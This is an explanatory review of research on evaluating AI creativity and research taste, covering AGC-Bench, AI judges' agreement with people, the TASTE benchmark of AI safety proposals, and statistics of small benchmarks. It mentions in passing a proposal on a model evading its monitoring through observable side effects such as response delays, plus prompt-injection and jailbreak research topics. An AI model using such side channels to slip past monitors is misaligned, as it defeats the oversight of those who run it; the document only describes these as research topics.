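For the 24 benchmarks that rely on AI judges, Beaty and colleagues used Judge Response Theory, which Nils Myszkowski and Martin Storme proposed in 2019 for ratings of creative work. The theory is adapted from exam design. Just as a harder question takes more ability to answer correctly, work must be better to get a 4 from a harsher judge.

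Suppose two judges score the same batch of stories, and the lenient judge gives a point more on average than the harsh one. If the lenient judge alone then gives story A a 4, and the harsh judge alone gives story B a 4, B is probably the better story despite the tied scores.

The full method works with probabilities:

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

θ is the quality of the response, βₖ is the quality at which the judge has an even chance of giving a score of k or higher, and α is how sharply the judge's scores respond to quality. Suppose α is 2 for both judges and story A has a quality of 0.5. If the threshold for a 4 is −0.5 for the lenient judge and 1 for the harsh judge, the probability that story A gets at least a 4 is 0.88 from the lenient judge and 0.27 from the harsh one. Nobody knows the actual qualities or thresholds, so a program searches for the values that best fit all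 the observed scores.

This search works only if judges score some of the same responses, so in AGC-Bench two of three judges scored each of 92,080 responses. GPT-4.1 mini was the most lenient, with an average threshold 0.90 standard deviations of quality below zero. Grok 4.1 Fast's average threshold was 0.46 below, and Gemini 3 Flash's was close to zero.

A separate threshold for each score is useful because a judge's severity isn't always constant. On some of the tests in *LLM Judges as Raters*, severity varied with the quality of the essay, so adding the same number of points to every score would not have corrected for it. The same equation can also check whether a single judge is consistent. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats versions of the judge's prompt, such as one with a typo and one that is paraphrased, as if they were separate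 judges. A reliable judge should measure the same quality under all of them.

The correction hardly changed the AGC-Bench ranking, which correlated at 0.95 with the ranking from one judge's raw scores. This is expected, because a harsh judge who scores every model lowers all their scores together. A more serious limitation is that the method compares the judges only with each other. If all three gave an extra half-point to polished prose, the corrected scores would still include it as if it reflected quality.

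The judges also disagreed far more on some tasks than on others. The correlation between two judges' scores was 0.88 on a creative-writing benchmark with a detailed scoring guide, but 0.30 on "shower thoughts", one-line musings about everyday life.

### One factor across six domains

Beaty and colleagues next asked whether the same models do well in every domain. They averaged each model's results within each domain and ran a factor analysis, which looks for hidden quantities that could explain why scores rise and fall together. One hidden quantity may account for most of the differences between models if those that write the best stories also produce the best metaphors and jokes, but several are needed if different models lead in each domain.

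The calculation rescales each domain's scores to have a variance of 1, so the total variance across the six domains is 6. The strongest factor accounted for 4.89 of this (81.5%), and no other factor accounted for more than 0.47. If every pair of domains had the same correlation r, the strongest factor would account for 1 + 5r, so 4.89 corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.78. Beaty and colleagues interpret this factor as general creativity and call it C, by analogy with g, the general intelligence factor in psychology.

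*CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a smaller benchmark, had suggested something different. It gave 17 models eight tasks in divergent thinking, creative writing and logical reasoning, and sorted its 17 measures into quality, novelty and diversity. The quality measures tended to correlate with each other even across tasks, as did the diversity measures, but the novelty measures often did not. For example, the surprisingness of a model's stories correlated at −0.25 with its ability to find new solutions to coding problems. With only 17 models, this correlation could easily be due to chance, but it is no sign of a strong positive link.

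Hou and colleagues argue that novelty always requires a point of comparison, which differs between tasks. A story's phrases may be new compared with existing text, a proof compared with known proofs, and an unusual use for a bottle compared with what most people would think of. There may be no reason to expect the same ability to produce all three.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Hou and colleagues compared individual measures, while Beaty and colleagues compared averages of about 11 datasets each, and averaging cancels out much of what is peculiar to each dataset. Suppose that any two datasets correlate at only 0.25. The averages of two groups of 11 would then correlate at

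(11 × 0.25) / (1 + 10 × 0.25) = 0.79

and six such averages would produce a factor that explains 82% of the variance. These numbers are invented, but they show that AGC-Bench's result is compatible with weak links between individual tests. A developer who runs just one creativity test may learn little about how the model would do on another.

### What the factor might be

Anything that makes some models better than others at everything would produce a dominant factor. General capability is the obvious candidate, given what Kearns found about model size.

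Beaty and colleagues tested this with puzzles that require analogies between strings of letters in shuffled alphabets, which a model can't solve by recalling familiar patterns. After they removed the part of each domain score that the puzzles predicted, the strongest factor still explained 76.8% of the variance. But this is a fairly weak test, because AGC-Bench scores correlate at only 0.55 with the puzzles, compared with 0.77 with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines public tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. Beaty and colleagues prefer the puzzles because the index mixes several abilities. That mixture is an advantage here, though, because the question is whether any common factor would remain after removing general capability of every kind.

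Model size is only part of the explanation. Among 42 models with published sizes, the total number of parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) had a correlation of 0.69 with the AGC-Bench score. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each word, and the correlation fell to 0.37 when Beaty and colleagues counted only the parameters in use. However, size is a crude measure of a model's capability, because newer models often outperform much larger older ones.

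Shared training methods are harder to rule out. Developers train their models on overlapping text and then adjust them in similar ways to please similar users. A company that improves this process will probably improve its models' stories, metaphors and jokes together, even if these depend on separate skills. The factor was stable when the researchers repeatedly analysed subsets of 60 of the 83 models, but this doesn't rule out shared training as the cause, because the models in every subset were trained in similar ways.

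The AI judges' shared preferences could also have created the factor. To test this, Beaty and colleagues analysed the datasets separately by scoring method. One factor explained 85.5% of the variance on the datasets scored by AI judges and 73.6% on those scored by formulas. So the judges did not create the pattern, though they may have strengthened it. The result also makes the general-capability explanation more plausible, because many of the formulas reward correct answers or similarity to a reference text rather than originality.

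The best evidence that AGC-Bench captures something beyond capability comes from a separate collection of 1,862 responses that people had rated for creativity. Beaty and colleagues had the models rate them too. Models with higher AGC-Bench scores agreed more closely with the human ratings (a correlation of 0.66), and a correlation of 0.34 remained after allowing for knowledge and reasoning. However, this is evidence about recognising creative work, and a model that does this well may not be good at producing it.

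### Asking for creativity, and comparing models with people

If a benchmark measures creativity, asking a model to be creative should raise its scores more than turning on reasoning does. Beaty and colleagues tested this on a separate set of five tasks: unusual uses for objects, scientific thinking, design problems, metaphors and short stories. Telling 18 models to "be creative" instead of "be effective" raised their scores by an average of 1.40 times the standard deviation of the change across models. Turning on reasoning in ten models raised scores by only 0.34 on the same measure.

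But the scores on these five tasks came from programs that measure novelty and diversity by statistical distance. An instruction to be creative probably makes a model's ideas range more widely, which raises these scores. AI judges found 99.4% of the responses valid, though a valid response isn't necessarily a good idea.

It is also unclear how much the result applies to the main benchmark, because model rankings on the five tasks and on the main benchmark correlate at only 0.56. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked 14th on the main benchmark but last of 80 on the five tasks, while the small Ministral 8B ranked 69th on the main benchmark and 3rd on the five tasks.

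Beaty and colleagues used the five tasks to compare 201 people with 80 models, after removing invalid entries. The top person scored 0.65 and the top model, Kimi K2, scored 0.53. When asked for uses for a brick, that person suggested a visual aid for explaining to one's parents why they can't activate an old phone. Kimi K2 suggested a pocket-sized "dumb-phone" for digital detox holidays. The human lead is small, and the larger human group had more chances to produce an exceptional score, so the result is weak evidence about whether people or models are more creative.

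Performance was more consistent across tasks among the models than among the people. The reported consistency figures (0.64 for models and 0.42 for people) correspond to average correlations between tasks of roughly 0.26 and 0.13. Even the models' correlation is far below the 0.78 between domains on the main benchmark. Part of this gap arises because each domain averages many datasets, but it is another reason not to treat C as a settled fact about how models create.

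### How closely AI judges match people

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, compared one AI judge with human readers. They collected 100 stories that people had posted on a Reddit writing forum, then had five recent models write another 100. The readers and the judge rated every story from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities, without knowing who wrote it.

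The readers rated the two groups almost equally creative, giving the human stories an average of 3.16 and the AI stories 3.27. The judge gave every AI story a 5 for creativity and the human stories an average of 4.90. It scored the AI stories significantly higher on all 11 qualities, while the readers did so on only two, authenticity and elaboration.

On the human stories, the rank correlation between the judge's scores and the readers' was 0.23 for creativity, 0.01 for surprise and 0.31 for elaboration, the highest of any quality. Readers' creativity ratings correlated most strongly with their ratings of novelty, originality, surprise and value, while the judge's correlated most strongly with its elaboration ratings. The judge may therefore have given higher creativity scores to more detailed stories. Automatic measures did no better. For example, the Creativity Index, which searches for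 a text's phrases on the web, had a correlation of 0.07 with readers' creativity ratings.

These results come from a single open-source judge that gave almost everything top marks. Its scores varied little, which limits how strongly they could correlate with anything. Other judges have done better. Beaty and colleagues trained an open model, AGC-Judge, on 48,299 of their corrected ratings and tested it on 718 short stories from an earlier study. Its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.65, about the same as an older GPT judge's.

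Both of those judges still favoured AI writing. Human raters gave the stories by people and by GPT-4 almost identical average scores, but the GPT judge scored GPT-4's stories 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale, and AGC-Judge scored them 0.51 points higher. A judge can therefore be fairly good at ranking stories and still be unfair when comparing people with models.

Polished style doesn't seem to fully explain why AGC-Judge scores models higher than people. In the five-task comparison, it gave models an average of 33.5 out of 50 and people 22.1. When another model rewrote 50 responses to make the human ones sound polished and the AI ones casual, while keeping the ideas, the average scores moved by about half a point. Warning the judge about its bias and telling it who had written each response reduced the gap from 11.4 points to 7.4.

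Professionals may have different standards from casual readers. In *Creativity Benchmark*, Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025), who work for the company Springboards.ai, had 16 models write campaign ideas and consumer insights for 100 brands. Then 678 people who work in advertising and marketing made 11,012 choices between pairs of responses. Based on these choices, the best model would beat the worst only about 61% of the time.

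Three AI judges then compared the same pairs under three sets of instructions. The correlation between their rankings of the models and the professionals' rankings ranged from 0.04 to 0.63, depending on the judge, the instructions and the type of task. Bhat and colleagues conclude that AI judges cannot replace expert review and can serve at most as a coarse filter.

The professionals' ranking is uncertain, though. Each model appeared in about 460 comparisons per type of task, which gives its win rate a standard error of roughly 2.3 percentage points. Within a task type, the best model seldom had more than a 57% chance of beating the worst. If a different group of 678 professionals had voted, the order would probably have changed somewhat, so even a perfect judge would not have reached a correlation of 1.

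Models and professionals may disagree partly because they have different background knowledge about the work. *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (2026) reports that models' and people's standards differ most on context. For example, a marketing professional may know what a brand's competitors did last year, but a model given only the slogan lacks that information.

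### Giving AI judges narrower questions

Evaluators can make judges more consistent by asking them to assess something more specific than creativity. In AlienBench, a model describes a creature from another planet. The task comes from the psychologist Thomas Ward, who found in 1994 that people mostly invent creatures with the basic features of Earth animals. Three AI judges check ten features, including symmetry, movement and reproduction, and count how many differ in kind from those of Earth animals. A creature that rolls gets a point for movement, but one with six legs doesn't, because it still walks.

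The AI judges agreed closely, with a reliability of 0.913 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Removing the judge from a model's own family didn't change that model's rank. However, Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen acknowledge that judges trained on similar text may agree for reasons unrelated to the scoring rules.

The narrow question also leaves out half of the standard definition of creativity, since the score doesn't depend on whether the creature makes sense or is interesting to read about. Any feature the description omits counts as ordinary, so longer descriptions have an advantage. The small open model Ministral 3 14B scored highest, at 6.55 out of 10, and GPT-6 Luna scored lowest, at 3.28. But when the prompt asked for a creature as different as possible from anything on Earth, every model scored at least 8.68. The first set of scores may therefore mostly reflect how a model interprets a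 loosely worded request.

All ten models outscored the 100 crowdworkers, who averaged 1.93 on the plainest prompt. The crowdworkers typically spent 11 minutes on the whole task and received about £1.14, so they had little reason to add details such as their creature's metabolism. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen do not regard these scores as a final human baseline.

### Agreement on craft and differences of taste

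In *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) argue that disagreement between judges of creative work, which has so far counted as error, is often a real difference of taste, and that evaluators should record it instead of removing it. Most of the researchers work for Contra, a network of freelance creative professionals, which also supplied the raters.

In the study, 28 professionals made about 15,000 judgements of AI-made landing pages, desktop apps, advertising images, brand images and product videos. They chose between two outputs at a time, explained their choices, and rated each output on how well it followed the prompt, how usable it was and how good it looked. The prompts covered three stages of a project: finding a direction, mocking it up and refining it.

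The professionals agreed more about whether an output followed the prompt than about whether it looked good. They tended to agree on faults such as unreadable text or a confusing layout. Once an output was technically competent, their choices depended more on personal preference. One reviewer described an advertising image as "editorial and stylish", while another thought it looked cheap.

Agreement also changed as the work progressed. On a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings), Hopkins and colleagues found that agreement on advertising images rose from 0.35 at the first stage to 0.55 at the last, as attention shifted to details that could be checked, such as typography. Agreement on landing pages fell from 0.48 to 0.33, because by the last stage all the models produced working pages and the reviewers were choosing by taste. The leading model changed between stages in four of the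 five domains. Hopkins and colleagues write that no model led throughout in any domain, but their table of win rates shows Gemini 3 Image first at every stage for brand images.

Averaging ratings makes sense for faults like unreadable text, because several people are less likely than one to miss a fault. When the ratings reflect taste, averaging can reward bland work. Suppose five designers rate two posters from 1 to 5. They give the first poster 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4, and the second, in the same order, 5, 5, 4, 1 and 1. The first has the higher average, 3.4 against 3.2, although three of the five designers prefer the second and nobody gives the first a 5. Training a model on such averages would teach it to avoid anything that some people dislike. Hopkins and colleagues recommend that developers make models reliable where professionals agree and easy to steer where they don't.

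The same objection applies to Amabile's technique. *Is Curiosity Killed by the CAT?* describes research on decorated Easter eggs, in which artists and craftspeople valued beauty and the risk of working on something so fragile, while priests and ethnographers cared more about tradition. Judges drawn from only one of these groups would agree with each other and miss the difference. The article recommends sorting works by the spread of their ratings as well as the average, so that researchers can separately examine the works judges disagree about.

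Low agreement doesn't prove that raters differ in taste, since tired or careless raters also disagree. The designers' written explanations are some evidence that they had reasons for their judgments, but the study had only about five raters per domain. Showing the same people the same images a few weeks later would be a stronger test. Someone who dislikes an image both times has a preference, while someone who dislikes it at first and later calls it stylish may have been guessing the first time.

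## Choosing between research proposals

Experts often disagree about research proposals too, and a poor choice between two projects can cost months of work. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* describes two studies in which different reviewers' scores for the same grant proposal correlated at only about 0.19 to 0.23, though two others found closer agreement. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of ρ means that two reviewers prefer the same one of two proposals with probability

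1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

which is about 56% when ρ is 0.2. Two people tossing coins would agree 50% of the time.

Anyone who wants to score a model's research taste against expert opinion therefore has to find opinions that other experts share. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), working at Anthropic, tried to do this for AI safety research, which aims to understand and reduce the risks from AI systems. In their benchmark, a model reads two proposals and predicts which one an experienced researcher preferred. They built it because safety research may have to be automated to keep pace if AI systems speed up AI development, and much of that research produces nothing that a program can check.

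### From 93 proposals to 92 pairs

Baig and colleagues began with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, in which one or two people spend four months on a safety project. Claude Opus 4.6 read each proposal and wrote questions that might have led to it. One question is about prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page. The questioner's defences keep scoring well on prompt-injection benchmarks, but real attacks that look nothing like the test set still get through, and the questioner asks what research would help. The team discarded questions that were vague or gave away the original idea, added some of their own, and ended up with 45.

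Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 short proposals for each question. The same model, acting as a judge, cut these to 20 and rated how closely each resembled one of the human proposals, as a rough sign of quality. With human guidance, an AI agent picked three per question for quality and variety, giving 135 proposals in all. After some polishing, each was a page or less. One is about whether a model trying to evade its monitoring could exploit side effects that it can observe from inside the system, such as delays in responses.

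Ten safety researchers rated the proposals, with four researchers rating each question. They scored each proposal from 1, for a typical language-model idea, to 5, for something an experienced full-time researcher might have proposed. They also rated their confidence on each question as weak, medium or strong. They had 90 minutes for every five questions, or six minutes per proposal. The four raters then split into two pairs, and each pair spent an hour discussing its disagreements on the five questions. Afterwards, each researcher revised their own scores.

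Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from pairs of proposals that the same researcher had scored at least two points apart and was strongly confident about after discussion. One proposal appeared in 40 of the initial 166 pairs, so the team limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. Only 18 of these pairs contain two answers to the same question.

### What discussion and confidence added

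Two people who have just discussed something tend to agree, whether or not they are right, so Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two raters who had discussed the same proposals separately. The table shows how often they agreed on proposals for the same question, grouped by the first researcher's confidence.

| | Weak | Medium | Strong | Any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
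| Before discussion | 56% | 49% | 59% | 53% |
| After discussion | 46% | 42% | 68% | 49% |

The improvement from 53% to 68% combines the effects of both steps. With discussion alone, agreement across all confidence levels fell slightly, from 53% to 49%. This fits earlier studies of peer review. *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2023) reports that discussion makes reviewers in the same group agree more, but two groups that discuss the same submission separately agree no more than before, and often less. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves only 10% to 13% of grant proposals across the funding line.

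Discussion seemed to help when the researcher was strongly confident. Agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but the 68% is based on just 58 comparisons and the rise is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. The evidence is better for proposals that the researcher scored at least two points apart. For strongly confident researchers and proposals from different questions, agreement was 59% before discussion and 79% after. Averaging two partners' scores from before they talked brought no improvement, so the benefit probably came from the conversation and not just from pooling two opinions.

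Recordings of the conversations suggest why some disagreements went away and others didn't. Claude Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model, sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work, and in 6% both found the text confusing. A conversation can clear up such problems. But 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings, and 21% from weighing importance, novelty and ease of execution differently. Another 5% concerned how well a proposal answered its question, and the rest had other causes.

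One pair of researchers discussed a plan to check whether jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) leave detectable traces. One liked it as a simple first step that later work could build on, while the other thought it lacked novelty. They agreed to disagree, and their rankings hardly changed.

### How good are people at the test?

Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would score 77% on the final benchmark. They could not measure this directly because most pairs combine proposals from two different questions, and often no independent researcher had rated both. For each proposal, they randomly chose the score of one of the two raters who had not discussed it with the researcher behind the label. They then excluded ties and checked whether the higher score went to the proposal that the label favoured.

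Suppose that proposal A is labeled as better than proposal B, and that the independent raters gave A a 2 and a 4 and B a 2 and a 3. Drawing one rating for each proposal gives four possible combinations. A wins two, loses one and ties one, so agreement on this pair is two-thirds, excluding the tie. Seven of the 92 pairs produced only ties, so the 77% is an average over the other 85. For two answers to the same question, the team could check directly which one each independent rater preferred.

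The random draws compare scores from different people, some of whom may score more harshly than others. This adds noise, so Baig and colleagues think the true figure is slightly higher. A stricter method uses only pairs where the same independent researcher scored both proposals. It gives 83%, but only 50 of the 92 pairs qualify. With so few pairs, the standard error is about five points, so the two estimates are compatible.

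The 77% estimate may also be too high, because the team used the same ratings to show that the filters worked and to calculate the estimate. Without the four most common proposals, human agreement falls to about 70%. The estimate also depends on which pairs the team removed to enforce the ten-appearance limit. When the team chose those pairs at random, agreement ranged from 70% to 82%.

Some of the labels are probably wrong, so even a perfect judge would not score 100%. If the labels and the independent scores are equally accurate, their 77% agreement implies that a perfect judge would score about 87%.

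### What the models scored

The team tested 19 models, all released by July 2026. They gave each model the researchers' scoring instructions and showed it every pair of proposals in both orders, with and without the motivating questions. Each time, the model gave a probability that the first proposal had scored higher. The team averaged these probabilities to get one answer per pair.

Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 59%, Claude Opus 5 scored 51% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48%. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models of the time at general tasks, but neither did better than chance here. Gemini 3.1 Pro came last at 41%. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) similarly found that AI judges' rankings of proposals agreed less with a human panel's ranking than individual human reviewers' rankings did.

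Small changes to the prompt affected the results about as much as changing the model did. The main test asked each model to predict a particular researcher's score. When the team asked for the model's own judgement instead, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62% and the small, older Haiku 4.5 from 56% to 62%, which put both ahead of Fable 5. When Kimi K3 also saw examples of the researchers' past ratings, it reached 66%. Examples did not help every model, and the written justifications often relied on crude rules about, for example, which techniques a researcher seemed to like.

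Fable 5 improved when it reasoned for longer, from 48% at the lowest effort setting to 60% at the highest. It also improved from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both formats. These results suggest that longer reasoning helps Fable 5, but both formats use the same 92 pairs, so the second result adds less evidence than a fresh set of pairs would. A gain of 12 points is only 11 more correct answers. If Fable 5 changed its answer on 40 pairs, the standard error of the gain is √40/92, or about 7 points, which makes the gain less than two standard errors. The evidence would be stronger if it changed only 25 answers.

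### Where the models went wrong

Baig and colleagues identified two main problems, one of which was sensitivity to the order of the proposals. Swapping the two proposals changed Qwen3.7-Max's probabilities by 25 percentage points on average, and models that shifted more tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.46). Some of this shift is ordinary inconsistency, since asking Qwen3.7-Max the same question twice in the same order changed its probabilities by 16 points. For Fable 5, both figures were about 4 points, so order had little effect beyond this inconsistency.

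The other problem was that models focused too much on the motivating question. They saw instructions stating that every proposal answered its question well enough and that raters should judge the ideas themselves. Even so, 42% of their justifications in same-question pairs relied mainly on how well each proposal answered the question, compared with 5% in different-question pairs. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on same-question pairs by an average of 17 points. Fable 5's accuracy on these pairs rose from 31% to 47%, compared with 69% on different-question pairs when it could see the questions. There are only 18 same-question pairs, though, so each one accounts for almost six points of accuracy.

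A less prominent result may be more informative about taste. The team had five models judge which proposal in each pair was more important, more novel and easier to carry out. The models' importance judgements correlated with their own preferences at 0.56 to 0.83, but with the researchers' preferences at only 0.07 to 0.23. The models' novelty judgements correlated with the researchers' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51, but with the models' own preferences at close to zero.

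The models could partly detect a quality that the researchers valued, but did not use it when choosing. If novelty judgements follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.4 means always picking the more novel proposal would match the label about 67% of the time, which is better than any model's main score. But this rule comes from looking at the answers, so it might not work as well on new proposals.

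### How much of a score is chance

The standard error of a percentage score has a simple formula, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends that evaluators report with every result:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A model that guesses would be right half the time on average, so with 92 pairs the standard error of its score is 0.5/√92, or 5.2 points. About 95% of such scores would fall within 1.96 standard errors of 50%, which is about 10 points either side. To narrow that margin to 5 points, the benchmark would need (1.96 × 0.5 / 0.05)², or about 384, independent pairs.

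Fable 5's 60% is at the edge of this range. It corresponds to 55 correct answers out of 92, and someone who guessed would do at least that well about 4% of the time. But Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if all of them had guessed independently, the chance that at least one would reach 55 is about one in two. The standard deviation of the scores is 5.1 points, almost the same as the 5.2 expected from guessing. Models with similar training tend to make similar guesses, which would reduce the spread, so the scores may still reflect some real differences. But the ranking is almost no help in judging which model has better taste.

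The usual formula can understate the uncertainty on small benchmarks. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. The problem is worst for scores near 0% or 100%, so it matters little here. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives the paper recommends, puts Fable 5's true score between 50% and 69%.

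A bigger concern is that the pairs are not independent. A model that badly underrates one proposal may get all ten of its pairs wrong, which would cost it 11 points. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured a similar effect on school mathematics problems that come in variants of a template. Scores on 100 problems varied more than three times as much when the problems came from 10 templates as when they came from 100. The standard correction multiplies the variance by

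1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of questions in each group and ρ is the correlation between answers within a group.

In TASTE, four proposals appear ten times each, always in separate pairs, so 40 of the 92 pairs include one of them. If ρ is 0.3 within each group of ten and the other 52 pairs are independent, the variance for the 40 grouped pairs is 3.7 times as large, and the 95% range for guessing widens from 10 points either side to about 15. The true range is probably wider still, because the pairs overlap in another way. Two scores on a five-point scale can be two points apart only if one of them is a 1, a 4 or a 5, and only 14 of the 50 proposals have such scores, so every pair must include one of these 14.

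The researchers' lead over the models is better supported than the models' ranking, because the 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is hard to explain by chance alone. But the lead also depends on the repeated proposals. On the 52 pairs without the four most common proposals, Fable 5 scored 62% and the human estimate was about 70%, a gap that could easily be chance with so few pairs.

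### What a correct answer means

Nobody has carried out the proposals, so a correct answer on TASTE means agreement with a researcher, who may be wrong. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) raises this point. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 beat the human experts on *TasteVal*'s own test, which scores experimental results. Baig and colleagues accept that they are measuring a proxy. They argue that a model that predicted experts' judgements well could still replace some of the feedback researchers now get from colleagues. That seems right, but such a model would also reproduce the experts' shared mistakes.

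It is unclear how widely the experts share these opinions. Each label comes from one researcher, and two of the ten researchers supplied 71% of the 92 labels (38 and 27). The estimated 77% agreement shows that their views are not purely personal, but a model could still gain several points by learning what these two people like.

The raters had between six months and four years of experience in safety research. Chris Olah observes that researchers get only a few pieces of feedback on their taste each year, which suggests that some of the raters had received almost none. Their instructions were to grade as if they were mentors in the Fellows Program, who are usually more senior. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that ten people from two organisations may not represent the field, and that some rated proposals outside their speciality. They say that keeping only strongly confident judgements reduces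 the second problem. Higher confidence did go with higher agreement after discussion, although confidence is often a poor guide to accuracy.

The filters also remove the decisions that need the most taste. A mentor usually has to choose among several proposals that look about equally promising, rather than between a typical chatbot idea and one worthy of a good research fellow. On such close choices, the researchers themselves agreed little more than half the time. But the filters make the models' low scores more informative, because a model that can't identify the better proposal when an expert sees a wide gap is unlikely to do so when the gap is narrow.

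Finally, Opus 4.6 both generated and selected the proposals, which probably removed many of the differences in quality that it could recognise. It scored 45% on those that remained. Models with similar training may find the remaining differences just as hard to see, and if so, they might do better on a more ordinary mix of proposals.

Baig and colleagues have some evidence that AI-written proposals can pass for human ones. In December 2025, they entered two such proposals, picked from 40, into the real selection round for the Fellows Program without telling the selectors. One ranked last and the other 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that a model had written them.

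### Disputes about the comparison and the purpose

Readers who discussed TASTE online objected that it compared people and models unfairly, because the researchers had talked to a colleague before settling on their scores and the models could not. A member of the team replied that a reasoning model should be able to use its thinking time better than a staged discussion would, but agreed that a fairer conclusion would be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. Researchers who had not yet talked to anyone agreed on only 59% of different-question pairs, even with strong confidence and a two-point gap. Those pairs were not from the benchmark itself, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Fable 5's 60%, but it gives little reason to think that a researcher working alone would do much better than Fable 5.

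Another reader pointed out that both sides had worked under tight limits. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models wrote fairly short answers without searching the web, so both may have judged less well than they could have.

The most basic objection was that TASTE amounts to a benchmark of general research taste, so if Anthropic trains models to do better on it, AI capabilities may advance faster as well as safety. The team member replied that skill on one hard-to-check task does not seem to carry over easily to others, since models would otherwise already be much stronger. Developers will in any case build tests of taste for research with measurable results, because those are cheaper. It is uncertain whether the skill they train will extend to safety questions without such results, and TASTE might help to find out. The team member conceded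 that capabilities research also involves judgements that are hard to check, and that a large collection of such benchmarks could help developers find training methods that improve taste in general.

The argument that skills transfer poorly offers limited reassurance. If training on these preferences doesn't carry over to other kinds of research, it may not carry over to new safety proposals either, and would then do little for safety. The case for TASTE depends on skill transferring within safety research but not far beyond it, and no one has yet shown that this happens.

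For now, the benchmark's size limits its use for either purpose. A developer would probably train several versions of a model and keep the one with the highest score. If two versions gave different answers on 40% of the pairs, Miller's formula for sample size implies that 92 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference in their scores only if it were about 18 points or more. That is roughly the difference between Fable 5's score and the human estimate. The team member expected most of the immediate benefit to come from the method of collecting reliable preferences, which researchers in any field could adopt.

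## Predicting an experiment's result before it is run

TASTE relies on experts' opinions of proposals, but researchers can also build a test from ideas that somebody has already tried. A model reads a research goal and two ideas for reaching it, then predicts which performed better. The ground truth is a measured result, so a model can disagree with every expert and still be right. This is probably the most direct way to measure research intuition, because the model has to predict an experiment's outcome without running it.

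### Turning conference papers into pairs

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took their pairs of methods from papers at leading AI conferences. These papers usually propose a method and compare it with older ones on several benchmarks. In one pair, the model has to predict which of two jailbreaking methods gets past a chatbot's safety rules more often.

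Wen and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to extract the goal, methods and scores from each paper, and to summarise each method without its results. They took the summaries of older methods from the papers that introduced them, because papers often describe rival methods briefly or unflatteringly. Both methods in a pair came from the same results table, because separate papers may use different settings. The winner was the method that did better on more benchmarks. They dropped ties and any pair with fewer than three benchmarks.

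They split the pairs at 1 June 2024, the official end of the training data for their main model, GPT-4.1. The 6,000 training pairs are older, and each of the 1,585 test pairs includes at least one idea published after that date. (A copy of the test set that they shared with another team had 1,750 pairs.) Sixteen students checked the test pairs against the original papers. The most common mistake was misreading whether a higher or lower number was better, since a high attack success rate is good in a paper about attacks and bad in a paper about defences. The share of wrong labels fell from 11% to 2.5% over four rounds of cross-checking.

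Wen and colleagues built a system with two parts. One searches for related papers from before June 2024, summarises them and discards the irrelevant ones. Because at least one idea in each pair is new, it looks for work on that idea's components. The other part is a version of GPT-4.1 that they fine-tuned, or trained further, on examples of this one task. On 600 test pairs, unmodified GPT-4.1 scored 42.0% without the search, 38.8% with summaries based on abstracts, which made it favour older ideas, and 53.0% with summaries of whole papers.

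### How a two-way choice can score below 50%

A score of 38.8% on a choice between two options looks worse than tossing a coin, but the scoring rule is stricter than usual. The model sees every pair twice, with the order swapped, and gets credit only if it picks the better idea both times. Someone who tossed a fair coin each time would succeed on 25% of pairs. More generally, a model that ignores the ideas and names the first one with probability q gets both answers right with probability

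q(1 − q)

which is never above 25%, and is zero if the model always names the first idea.

Under this rule, a score of 50% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model changes its choice when the order changes. A model that never changes its choice and is right half the time is only guessing. A model that contradicts itself on 40% of pairs and still scores 50% is right on 50 of the 60 pairs in every hundred where its choice is stable, or 83%. Wen and colleagues describe GPT-4.1's 51.9% on the full test set as no better than random guessing, which is true only if swapping the order hardly ever changed its answers. TASTE does not have this ambiguity, because Baig and colleagues averaged the two orders, so guessing scored 50%.

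### The fine-tuned system and the experts

Fine-tuning raised GPT-4.1's score on the full test set from 51.9% to 77.0%. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 did about as well as unmodified GPT-4.1, even with the same search. Fine-tuning the older GPT-3.5 raised its score only from 45.0% to 53.7%. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that the pairs contain no trivial shortcut, since a weaker model could have learned one too.

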